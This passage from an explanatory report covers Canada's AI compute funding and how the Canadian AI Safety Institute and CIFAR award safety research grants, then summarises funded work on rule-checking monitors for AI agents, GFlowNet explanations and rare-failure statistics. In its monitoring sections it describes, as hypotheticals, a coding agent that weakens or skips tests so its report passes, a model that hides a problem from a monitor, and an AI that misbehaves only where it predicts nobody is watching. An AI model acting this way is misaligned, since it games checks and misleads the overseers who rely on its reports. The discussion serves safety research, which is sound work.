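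The 2026 budget's pledge to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts addresses a separate problem, which is who gets to use new data centres. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the Prime Minister who helped design the 2024 strategy, told BetaKit that 500 megawatts was a reasonable target but might meet only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. The 500 megawatts may overlap with the 850 megawatts in AI for All, so adding the two could overstate the planned capacity.

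### Whether the spending will keep firms and researchers in Canada

The government's main argument is that people and companies will go where the compute is. AI for All adds that almost 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up headquartered in another country. It also argues that companies training models on foreign clouds send money abroad and place their data and intellectual property outside Canadian jurisdiction.

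This argument has some merit, since a researcher who needs hundreds of GPUs can't do the work in a country where they are unavailable, whatever the salary. The Access Fund also requires a Canadian research team and a plan to keep the benefits of any intellectual property in Canada. But AI for All itself lists compute as only one of the reasons AI specialists go abroad, along with higher pay, faster immigration and more capital. The government can't show results yet because the supercomputer doesn't exist and the fund's first recipients got their awards only in 2026.

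A fair test would compare firms that received Access Fund money with similar applicants that were narrowly rejected, and count how many of each were still in Canada a few years later. The survival of subsidized firms alone would prove little, because ISED chose them partly for their commercial prospects.

Some critics of this spending want stricter conditions on ownership. Others want the government to move faster, which stricter conditions could make harder.

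The most developed objection concerns foreign ownership. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, has called for a narrower definition of "Canadian" in federal programmes so that public money doesn't end up with foreign firms. Its managing director, Vass Bednar, welcomed the Access Fund's new rules as "the clearest definition we've seen", and the institute wants similar criteria for federal contracts in general. An ISED spokesperson told McIntyre that the definition applied only to the fund's new subsidy. A foreign-owned data centre could therefore still fit the published terms of the AI Compute Challenge, which has more than twice the Access Fund's original budget.

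This objection reflects a worry that a foreign government could order a company based in its territory to hand over data or withdraw a service, even if the machines are in Canada. ISED shares this worry and wrote in AI for All that Canada's infrastructure should not depend on platforms that a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. It also admitted that foreign companies own and control most of the country's AI data centres and cloud services.

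Canadian-owned compute still depends on foreign chips. Factories abroad make almost all GPUs, and a foreign government that restricted exports could stop a Canadian owner from expanding or replacing its equipment. The machines already in Canada would keep working, so ownership offers better protection against a sudden loss of service than against falling behind over several years. AI for All promises to improve domestic chip design and fabrication, and the AI Compute Challenge is open to chip makers. Tenstorrent, a chip designer with Canadian roots, has lobbied the government for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts, according to another of McIntyre's reports.

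The government took eight months to turn the 2024 announcement into a strategy, and another 16 months to invite applications for the supercomputer. Federal AI advisers have urged the government to help speed up the construction of data centres, The Logic reported. Some of the delay came from consultation, competition and parliamentary control over spending. The government foresaw the delay and set aside the $200 million for existing systems. This is probably the quickest way to help researchers because the sites and their staff are already in place.

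Economists would also ask whether the subsidy pays for compute that firms would have bought anyway. Applicants to the Access Fund must already have a contract with a provider or be arranging one, which shows that they need the compute but also that many could probably have paid for at least some of it themselves. Another question is whether a subsidy helps when supply is short. Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab, a Canadian AI company, told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". If he is right, helping firms pay will mostly raise prices or move those firms ahead of other customers until someone builds more data centres. That would make the slower programmes, which add capacity, more important than the Access Fund, which has so far funded the most companies.

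### Whether safety researchers get any of this compute

None of the three programmes reserves compute for AI safety research. The Access Fund, which is furthest along, excludes most safety researchers because only for-profit companies can lead an application. This rules out university laboratories and non-profits such as LawZero, which Bengio founded in Montréal in 2025 to develop AI systems that are safe by design. A start-up that sells tools for testing models could apply, but ISED would assess it on its commercial potential like any other company. The AI Compute Challenge admits universities only as partners in a commercially viable project.

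The supercomputer will be open to academic researchers, including those who study safety. It would help them most with work that requires training or modifying large models, such as studying how a harmful behaviour develops during training. ISED lists advancing the "safe, ethical, and responsible use" of AI among the activities the programme can fund, but applicants earn no points for safety research in the assessment. They must describe at least three examples of work that their machine would suit, none of which has to involve safety. Unless the eventual rules for sharing the machine give them priority, safety researchers will compete with everyone else for time on it.

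Expanding existing systems could help safety researchers sooner. Some Canada CIFAR AI Chairs who work on safety are based at the national AI institutes, whose machines are among those ISED said it might expand. It is hard to tell how much safety research already runs on these systems, because ISED's programme documents classify users as researchers, companies or government, not by subject. Researchers can also get compute from outside the $2 billion, for example through grants from the Alignment Project, an international fund for safety research.

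CAISI's best prospect is probably the secure facility. The NRC, which carries out the institute's government projects, is to lead the facility with Shared Services Canada, and the facility's purposes include national security research. Government scientists could use it to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, while keeping the model and the results from outsiders. However, ISED's description of the facility does not mention CAISI, so the institute has no published right to use it.

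## How the institute is organized and awards research money

CAISI consists of an office in ISED, a grants programme at CIFAR and government projects at the NRC. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister from shortly after the launch, describes this design as a way to use existing organizations and partnerships. The government didn't have to build a laboratory or a granting agency, and CIFAR opened a call for proposals within about three months of the launch.

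| Part of CAISI | Role | Arrangement | Announced share of the first $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISED office | Policy coordination, foreign partners, oversight of the research agenda | Part of the department | Part of the remaining $23 million |
| CIFAR | Grants for research that outside experts propose | Contribution agreement | $27 million |
| NRC | Projects that serve government priorities | Memorandum of understanding with ISED | Part of the remaining $23 million |

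The two research streams differ mainly in who chooses the research question. CIFAR publishes broad themes, and researchers propose projects that fit them. In the NRC's stream, the government starts with its own needs, such as a joint test with a foreign institute. The NRC had begun 13 such projects, on subjects including deepfake detection and autonomous AI agents, by the time of ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025).

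### Legal basis and leadership

The government created CAISI by an administrative decision. In its descriptions of the institute, ISED cites no act of Parliament as its basis and says only that the department has a mandate to lead it. ISED's *2025–26 Departmental Plan* lists the money for outside research as a contribution programme that ends in 2028–29. Parliament approves that money each year through the estimates, the government's detailed spending requests.

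A minister could therefore merge CAISI into another office, or let it lapse when its funding ends, without new legislation. CIFAR is somewhat more secure than the rest of the institute because it has a signed agreement, but its payments still depend on the annual votes. CAISI has no regulatory authority. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) describes the institute's role as funding research and informing policy options.

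ISED leads CAISI, according to the institute's web page, which names no director. As minister for AI, Solomon answers questions about the institute in Parliament. A September 2025 update to Werner's *Canada Launches National AI Safety Institute to Address Risks and Build Trust* (2024), on the website of the auditing firm BABL AI, says that the government appointed Elissa Strome as CAISI's first executive director in February 2025. This is probably a mistake. Strome did join the CIFAR programme's advisory council that month, but CIFAR still gave her title as executive director of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in January 2026.

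The institute's best-known figures, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, co-direct the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR. Régis is a professor of health law at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila, and Papernot is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. No published document gives them authority over the NRC's projects or the ISED office.

### The agreement with CIFAR

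CIFAR's $27 million is the only part of the first $50 million that outsiders can follow closely. ISED committed the money in agreement 515446, which is listed in the federal database of grants and contributions and runs from 8 November 2024, four days before the institute's launch, to 31 March 2029.

ISED's two briefing notes describe the roles of its own office and the NRC but don't divide the other $23 million between them. Because the NRC is a federal body, money for its projects wouldn't normally appear in a database of payments to outside recipients. Over five years, $23 million averages $4.6 million a year for the office's staff, the NRC's research and any joint testing with other countries. Without the split, nobody outside government can work out how much Canada spends on its own model testing.

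The database entry also lists what ISED expects from CIFAR: new knowledge and skills, collaboration between institutions, evidence that policy-makers can use, and trained researchers who stay in the field. It gives no numerical targets or interim deadlines for these. CIFAR's *Financial Statements of The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2025) are slightly more specific and mention methods, benchmarks and guidelines that could inform standards and regulation. AIDA, the proposed regulation most likely to use them, lapsed two months after the agreement began.

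CIFAR's audited accounts cover the first five months. By 31 March 2025, the government had paid or still owed CIFAR $3.0 million under the agreement, and CIFAR had spent $1.6 million.

| CIFAR's spending on the programme, to 31 March 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Priority-driven research | $1,111,000 |
| Research capacity building | $355,000 |
| Engagement and networking | $35,000 |
| Other | $144,000 |
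| Total | $1,645,000 |

The accounts show $1.1 million for research in the fiscal year that ended in March 2025, but CIFAR didn't announce its first grants until June. Those grants were worth $1.0 million and had a February application deadline, so CIFAR may have charged most of them to that fiscal year before announcing the winners. However, the accounts don't name the recipients, and the $1.1 million could also include money for the national AI institutes. Adding the $1.6 million to the grants announced later would therefore risk counting some of the money twice.

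### How CIFAR chooses projects

CIFAR planned to set the research programme's first priorities using the international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio was leading (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). In February 2025, Régis and Papernot said they would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and leave aside the longer-term possibility that a much more intelligent AI could threaten human survival. They also ruled out research on AI's energy use and other environmental effects, to keep a modest budget focused.

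CAISI never separated present and future risks very strictly. Strome told Hemmadi at the launch that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks, and the first round of grants included work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend.

A Research Council advises CIFAR on the programme. In February 2025 its 11 members were the two co-directors and nine others from the three national AI institutes, the NRC, the University of British Columbia and CIFAR. CIFAR recruited three members at large through an open call. The council meets monthly by video, and members receive a small annual honorarium. They serve part-time, which keeps administrative costs down but limits how closely they can supervise two dozen projects.

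Catalyst Projects are small, short grants for new lines of research. CIFAR opened the second round, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, on 3 October 2025, for research on how AI systems and the people and institutions around them affect each other. Each application could have one or two principal investigators. Each investigator needed a faculty position at a Canadian university, and the lead had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities, such as law, economics or philosophy. CIFAR offered to find technical partners for applicants who lacked them.

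Applicants had six weeks to submit up to seven pages on their project, a detailed budget and an explanation of how the work fitted CAISI's priorities. The Research Council and outside experts then scored each proposal:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Potential societal impact | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility | 15% |
| Mix of disciplines on the team | 10% |

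The applicants' record counts for less than half as much as the project's likely impact. This suits a programme meant to bring new people into AI safety, since a strong sociologist who has never worked on the subject can still score well. It also makes reviewing hard, because reviewers mostly have to guess at the societal impact of research that hasn't started.

Successful applicants could receive up to $70,000 a year for up to two years. They may spend it on salaries, students, equipment, travel and similar direct costs, but no more than 20% of a project's costs can go to compute. At the maximum grant, that is $28,000 over two years, enough for many experiments on existing models but far too little to train a large one. Papernot said at the February 2025 webinar that the government's $2 billion for compute "is really just keeping us afloat".

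CIFAR expected to decide in January 2026 but announced the results on 28 March. It had planned to fund up to six projects but chose eight. The projects had to start before 31 March, the last day of the federal fiscal year. Recipients must report after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing, and present their findings to the Research Council and at the programme's annual meeting. The call doesn't require them to publish, but Lowey reported that the programme's work would generally be public and open source.

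### Three ways to receive a grant

CIFAR has changed the terms of its Catalyst Projects once. The first round, which was also open to technical researchers, paid $100,000 for one year. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, listed ten winners, each of whom could use the grant to support up to two postdoctoral researchers. The later grants pay less per year but can last two years and total up to $140,000. The longer term probably helps anyone who has to recruit a researcher before starting work.

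Solution Networks are larger than Catalyst Projects and have to build something that people outside the university could use, whereas a Catalyst Project can end with a research finding. CIFAR announced the first two networks in November 2025. Each receives $700,000 over two years, according to the University of Waterloo's *Computer science professors receive CIFAR grants for AI safety* (2025). One works on AI-generated evidence in court and the other on how AI systems treat dialects.

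CIFAR invited proposals for up to three more networks in spring 2026. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026), a Memorial University notice to its researchers, lists the conditions. A team has two co-directors and up to four other members, at least one of whom must belong to a national AI institute. It must produce prototypes, practices or tools that reduce the risks of advanced AI. CIFAR said it would reject purely technical proposals and those mainly intended to advance a field of study.

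The call had two streams. One covered the risks of synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio or video, and required most members of each team to be based in Canada. The other covered AI safety in the Global South and required each team to have at least one member in Canada and one in the region where the team would apply its solution. People from government or industry could join teams in either stream, but CIFAR would not pay them a stipend.

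Applications closed on 21 April 2026, and CIFAR appears not to have announced any winners by early December. In June, CIFAR's page on the networks still listed the November 2025 pair as its latest in AI safety. The delay isn't unusual so far, since the first competition took eight and a half months from the call in March 2025 to the announcement. A similar timetable would put the second set of awards at the end of 2026.

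#### The Alignment Project

The third route is the Alignment Project, a British fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities as partners. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, put the fund at more than £15 million, with up to £1 million for each project. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, and AISI researchers offered advice. Private investors were also to back commercial uses of alignment research.

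CAISI promised up to $1 million through CIFAR. CIFAR reserved the money for Canadian research, although BetaKit's headline, *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, could suggest that it went to Britain. Canada's pledge was about 3% of the coalition's total, which BetaKit gave as $29 million. In return, Canadian researchers could apply through AISI to a much larger scheme and receive help that CIFAR's own grants don't include, especially compute.

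*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) announced four Canadian projects in February 2026. Each receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible extension for a second. This is more than a Catalyst Project grant but less than a tenth of the Alignment Project's maximum grant, which is larger than CAISI's whole contribution.

The first year of the four grants costs $660,000, which leaves $340,000 of the pledge. The remainder would fund a second year for two of the projects at the full rate. Extending all four would bring the total cost to $1.32 million, so CIFAR would have to add money, pay less in the second year or choose which projects to extend. Canada and the UK renewed their wider partnership on AI security in October 2026 (ISED, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

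### How much CIFAR has awarded

In *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, Davidson (2026) reported that the programme had "deployed" $2.4 million across 12 projects in 2025. Calculating from the published grant terms gives the same total, and the later awards can be added the same way.

| Announced | Awards | Amount for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 Catalyst Projects | $100,000 for one year | $1.0 million |
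| November 2025 | 2 Solution Networks | $700,000 over two years | $1.4 million |
| February 2026 | 4 Alignment Project grants | $165,000 for the first year | $0.66 million |
| March 2026 | 8 sociotechnical Catalyst Projects | up to $140,000 over two years | over $1 million |
| Total | 24 projects | | about $4.1 million |

The March figure comes from *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026). Eight grants at the maximum would total $1.12 million, so the teams must have received close to the full amount on average.

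These amounts are commitments, and calling them all "deployed" overstates how much had been spent. The two networks had just started when the year ended, so most of their $1.4 million was still unspent.

The awards equal about 15% of CIFAR's $27 million. CIFAR announced the last of them at the end of March 2026, when 31% of the agreement's term had passed. By early December, 47% of the term had passed, and CIFAR had apparently announced no further awards. If it funds three more networks at $700,000 each, the total will rise to $6.2 million, or 23% of the $27 million.

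#### What the count leaves out

The list of awards doesn't show everything the agreement pays for. Hemmadi reported at the launch that the $27 million would also subsidize hiring staff scientists at Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute to study safety. The announced grants don't include these scientists' salaries or the cost of CIFAR's own staff, meetings and training. In the first five months, CIFAR spent 6% of the money in 9% of the time. That gap is much smaller than the one the awards alone suggest for the later period.

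The subsidy to the institutes could be large. *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) describes a five-person safety team that Amii built in 2025 alongside the CIFAR programme: a leader, two research scientists, an engineer and a postdoctoral fellow. The article doesn't give the team's cost or the source of its salaries. If all three institutes had teams of that size, at an assumed $150,000 per person each year, and the agreement covered the full cost, the teams would use $9 million over four years, a third of the $27 million. CIFAR could clear up most of this uncertainty by publishing what it pays each institute.

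Even so, the grants have started slowly. Some delay is normal for a new programme, which has to appoint a council, write rules and find applicants in a small field. Holding money back may also be reasonable, since a programme that committed everything in 2025 would have none left for research on the AI systems of 2027.

The agreement expires in March 2029, so a two-year project that starts after March 2027 would outlast it. Unless ISED extends the term, CIFAR has about four months from early December 2026 to start projects of that length, including any new Solution Networks on the same terms as the first. After that, it can offer only shorter grants. The second $50 million for CAISI, which the government announced in June 2026, may make an extension more likely, but the strategy didn't divide that sum among CIFAR, the NRC and ISED.

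### CIFAR's independence from the government

CIFAR describes its programme as "independently leading" Canadian research on AI safety and as the "independent scientific research engine" of CAISI. It also calls the programme a core component of a government institute. Both descriptions are fair, because CIFAR has much more independence in choosing projects than in choosing subjects.

CIFAR writes the calls for proposals, and its council and outside experts review the submissions. The researchers it funds are mostly university professors, who don't work for the minister and can usually publish results the government dislikes. The October 2025 call invited scholars to critically examine the concept of safety. In the NRC's stream, by contrast, the government sets the task and a federal laboratory carries it out.

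The government has more influence over the agenda. ISED's office oversees CAISI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), and applicants for Catalyst Projects must explain how they address CAISI's priorities. The NRC has a representative on the Research Council. The Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group also works with CAISI to set research priorities, according to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. None of this is improper for a publicly funded programme, and the themes are broad enough to fit most AI safety research. But a subject the government preferred to avoid might never appear in a call for proposals, and researchers would then have no rejection to challenge.

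Funding also gives the government influence over CIFAR. In 2024–25, federal funding made up 72% of CIFAR's revenue of $59.4 million. The safety programme accounted for less than 3%, while the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy accounted for half. CIFAR could survive losing the safety programme, but a serious dispute with ISED over a safety project might put the much larger AI strategy at risk. CIFAR's leaders would know this without a threat from the government.

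No statute protects the programme, so the terms of the contract matter. The public summary of agreement 515446 covers its purpose and expected results, but not whether ISED can veto a project, see findings before publication or end the funding early. Publishing those clauses would be better evidence of CIFAR's independence than describing it as independent.

Research that embarrassed a company the government supports would be a harder case. Cohere has received federal money for compute and a federal investment, and has signed a memorandum of understanding with the government that includes safety research with CAISI. If a CIFAR-funded team found a serious flaw in one of Cohere's models, the same department would be responsible for both the institute that funded the research and the programme that subsidized Cohere.

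The programme also has to stay independent of the researchers it funds. All ten of the first Catalyst Projects had at least one team member at a national AI institute, and people from those institutes sit on the Research Council. Bengio, one of the ten recipients, led the report that guided the programme's first priorities and chairs the government's advisory group on safe AI. Canada has few senior AI safety researchers, so some overlap is unavoidable, and excluding every adviser would rule out many of the strongest applicants. The usual protection is for reviewers to withdraw from decisions about colleagues. In its October 2025 call, CIFAR mentions outside experts, who should help, but doesn't explain how the council handles such conflicts.

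## Funded research on how AI models behave and fail

Twelve of the 24 projects that CIFAR has funded study how to check what AI models do, work out why they do it, measure how often they fail, and correct them. Eight received Catalyst grants in June 2025, and four received Alignment Project grants in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and made 60 awards.

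| Problem | Catalyst grants, June 2025 | Alignment Project, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether AI agents follow rules | Sheila McIlraith | none |
| Finding the reasons behind a model's output | Yoshua Bengio | none |
| Finding failures and measuring how often they happen | Gauthier Gidel | Bei Jiang |
| Understanding and correcting what models learn | Mijung Park | Linglong Kong; Yonatan Kahn |
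| Groups of AI agents | Gillian Hadfield | Zhijing Jin |
| Safety in laboratories, vehicles and software | Alán Aspuru-Guzik; Foutse Khomh, Lei Ma and Randy Goebel; Jackie Cheung and Jin Guo | none |

CIFAR's announcements describe the researchers' plans. The clearest published result so far comes from a November 2026 paper in which McIlraith's group at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute credited its Catalyst grant.

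### Checking whether AI agents follow rules

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending messages or running code. Companies usually govern agents with written instructions, and may have to pay when an agent doesn't follow them. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy its chatbot made up.

McIlraith's project aims to turn such instructions into rules that people can read and a computer can check. Brooks gave the example of a system that extracts formal rules from a training manual. McIlraith's group has published two methods for the checking.

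#### Rules about the order of events

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) dealt with rules that play out over time, such as "if a valid invoice arrives, someone must eventually pay it". The payment may come at once or months later, so no single message shows whether the agent complied. They write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Their system, TRAC, then works in three steps:

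1. A language model reads each entry in the agent's log and labels the relevant facts, such as "invoice received" or "payment made".
2. A conventional program rewrites the rule to leave only what the agent still has to do. After an invoice arrives, for instance, the remaining rule includes a payment.
3. The program reports the rule as satisfied, violated or undecided, and lists the log entries behind that verdict.

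The group proved that if every label is correct, the program never wrongly reports a rule as satisfied or violated. Mistakes can therefore come only from the labels or from a badly written rule. It is easy to write a bad rule. Under the invoice rule, for example, an unpaid invoice stays "undecided" forever because a payment could always come later, so a company that wants an alarm has to put a deadline in the rule.

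The researchers tested TRAC on logs from language-model agents in three simulated settings: parcel delivery, cooking and simple science experiments. TRAC used a small model for labelling and found violations more accurately than much larger models that judged the logs directly. This comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the researchers produced the reference answers by running TRAC's own program with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only for labelling errors, while the larger models could also lose them for reasoning errors.

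Another experiment gives more direct evidence that language models struggle with timing. The researchers generated artificial logs and asked models whether one event had eventually followed another, with the two events one to 1,000 steps apart. Smaller models began to make more mistakes at a gap of about ten steps, and their accuracy fell nearly to chance as the gap grew. The most capable models handled this simple rule well but were also less accurate on a more complicated one.

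TRAC can also try to prevent violations by sampling what an agent might do over the next three steps and intervening if the risk is too high. The researchers tried three interventions: picking the best of five possible outputs, reminding the agent of the rule, and switching to a model instructed only to obey the rules. For every agent and setting, at least one intervention reduced violations without much loss in task performance. A company would still have to find out which one works for its own agent.

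This paper acknowledges the federal science research council, the Communications Security Establishment (Canada's signals intelligence agency) and the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, but not the Catalyst grant. It is better seen as groundwork for the CAISI project than as a result of it.

#### Checking a thousand rules at once

The paper that does credit the Catalyst grant, along with the same three funders, is *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026). It addresses the large number of rules a chatbot may have to follow, and estimates that more than 2,000 distinct rules applied to one that New York City ran for businesses. Asking a large model about each rule separately would be too slow during a conversation.

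Their verifier is a small language model that reads the conversation once, then answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to a question about each rule. The questions don't affect one another, so adding or reordering rules doesn't change the other answers. On a single high-end GPU, the verifier checked a text of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) against 1,000 rules in 1.8 seconds.

The team trained the verifier on 394,000 examples, then gave it further training for each test.

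| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar regulations | 60 invented conversations, with rules from EU and US law | 88.8% of answers correct, compared with 83.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 |
| New regulations | 40 invented conversations about health care and payments | 77.7% correct, compared with 75.5% for GPT-5.4 |
| Insurance calls | 50 real telephone calls | Approved 19% to 26% of violations |
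| DynaBench, a public benchmark | 543 dialogues with about 14 rules each | Score of 0.885 out of 1, compared with 0.922 for a larger model |

The first two rows show that a small, cheap model can compete with a much larger one on a narrow task. They don't show that the verifier is the better judge in general, because GPT-5.4 had no extra training for these tests and ran at a low reasoning setting. The lead on new regulations is also small enough that chance could explain it.

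The insurance calls are the most informative test because they are the only real conversations about compliance. The verifier approved about a fifth of the violations, usually with high confidence, so a company that sent only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would miss most of these errors. Training on the 394,000 examples, one of the paper's main contributions, didn't improve results on these calls.

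The verifier seems more useful as a filter. On DynaBench, Pitis and colleagues had it pick the three rules an agent had most likely broken and pass them to the larger model. Together the two scored 0.946, higher than either one alone. They recommend using the verifier this way, for monitoring and for referring cases to a stronger judge, but don't consider it reliable enough to enforce rules alone. They haven't tested it against an agent trained to get past it.

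Both methods need someone to translate the original rules first. The group wrote many of TRAC's formulas by hand and used GPT-5.4 to prepare most of the verifier's questions. A general way to translate a manual and check the translation is still future work. The Catalyst project set out to build something close to this.

### Finding the reasons behind a model's output

Bengio's Catalyst project aims to infer the hidden reasons behind a text and use them in a guardrail that monitors AI agents. A monitor that checks rules can flag what an agent did but not why, and the agent's own explanation may leave out the real reason.

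The project uses generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. Researchers first applied them to problems such as finding new molecules and later to language models, according to *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026).

The idea starts from Bayes' rule. If *x* is the text and *z* is a possible explanation of it, the probability that *z* is right is proportional to P(z) × P(x|z). P(z) is how plausible the explanation was before anyone saw the text, and P(x|z) is how likely the text would be if the explanation were true.

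Suppose a coding agent reports that its program passed all the tests. The numbers here are invented.

| Possible explanation | Plausibility beforehand | Chance of this report if true | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program passed the tests | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 80% |
| The agent never ran the tests | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 12% |
| The agent weakened the tests until the program passed | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 8% |

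A monitor that kept only the most likely explanation would accept the report. If it instead sampled explanations in proportion to the products, it would find a problem in about one sample in five, which may be reason enough for a person to look at the code before the company releases it.

The arithmetic is easy with three explanations, but ordinary language allows far too many to list, so nobody can calculate the total needed to turn the products into probabilities. A GFlowNet doesn't need the total. It builds an explanation piece by piece, and training adjusts its choices until it produces each complete explanation in proportion to its score, here P(z) × P(x|z). *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on the method, notes that scientists often face the same problem of sampling from a distribution whose total they can't compute.

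Ordinary reinforcement learning suits this task less well because it trains a model to get the highest score it can, so the model may settle on one high-scoring explanation and stop producing the others. The Alignment Project's *Probabilistic Methods* gives this as a reason to use GFlowNets, and connects them to Bengio's larger goal of an AI that people can ask what it believes, rather than what a human would say.

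The method has two main difficulties. A GFlowNet samples in the right proportions only if it has been fully trained, and the Alignment Project notes that researchers have no efficient way to measure how close a trained network is to that point. The results also depend heavily on the starting plausibilities. If the monitor gave "the agent weakened the tests" a plausibility of 0.001 instead of 0.05, that explanation's share would fall from 8% to about 0.2%, and the monitor would almost never raise it. A language model that supplied these numbers could therefore hide a problem by giving it too low a plausibility.

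Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has a separate Alignment Project award for a related system called Scientist AI. This award isn't one of the four that CIFAR announced. One part of Scientist AI proposes hypotheses, another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

### Measuring very rare failures

Some failures are so rare that ordinary testing will probably never produce one, but they still matter when millions of people use a model. Jiang, at Amii and the University of Alberta, wants to estimate how often such failures occur with statistical tools that other fields use for rare events. Brooks reported that without these estimates, developers can't compare models on rare failures or tell whether a new version is worse.

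Another reason the Alignment Project has to fund this work is that an AI system trying to escape human supervision might misbehave only in the few situations where it predicted nobody would notice. A normal test would almost certainly miss those situations.

#### Why ordinary testing needs so many tests

Suppose a model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits a perfect result with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

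(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table applies it to an imaginary service that handles 100 million requests a day.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate that fits the result | Possible failures a day |
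|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 574,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 100 |

A developer who wants to show that a model fails less than once in a million requests needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. Grading three million answers at ten seconds each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. An automatic grader would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, someone would have to check 300 false alarms.

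The first row matches AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a perfect result on a benchmark of that size favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. The same benchmark can therefore give good evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones.

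Kaur also argues that better tests can provide more evidence than additional ones. An expert attack that usually succeeds against unsafe models and usually fails against safe ones provides a lot of evidence in a few attempts. An attack that works on almost every model provides very little.

The rule of three also assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will send. A developer who tests a model on three million polite questions learns little about how it will respond to people trying to get around its safeguards. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of tests, because it could mean no failures or a small number rounded down.

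#### How rare-event statistics could help

CIFAR's announcement doesn't name the tools Jiang will use, but other groups have recently tried several on language models.

One approach splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million failure could be the last of six stages, each of which happens in one out of ten cases that reached the stage before:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

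The researcher tests a batch of prompts, keeps the 10% that came closest to failure, creates variations of those and repeats. With 1,000 prompts per stage, this takes about 6,000 tests instead of millions. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, sometimes with as few as 200 tests. They also measured extreme repetition in ten of the models.

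The length of an answer is easy to measure, so the researchers could tell which prompts came closest to producing the behaviour. Many dangerous failures have no obvious near misses. For example, a model either reveals a password or doesn't, so researchers can't rank prompts by how close they came. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts artificially, and they warn that their probabilities don't show how often the behaviour happens in normal use.

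Another approach, importance sampling, uses a second model that fails more often. If the second model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this to harmful answers and shows that the estimate's accuracy depends on choosing a good second model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that a related method, which searches for unusual prompts, often finds no examples of the rarest failures. The method then returns an estimate of zero, which is dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is.

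In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using the second model. They monitor the original model while it writes and use more computing power on unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Their method needs access to the model's internal signals, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

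These methods estimate the rate of a failure that someone has already defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses failures nobody has thought of. As testing continues, its method updates an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure, and the developer stops testing once the limit is low enough.

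*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as in its infancy. Jiang's plan for a single framework could be useful at this stage because existing methods make different assumptions and their results are hard to compare. For an institute like CAISI, a practical result would be a standard way to report estimates of rare failures, including the prompts, the number of tests and the uncertainty.

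Gidel's Catalyst project at Mila complements this work by helping developers find weaknesses in their language models.

### Correcting what models have learned

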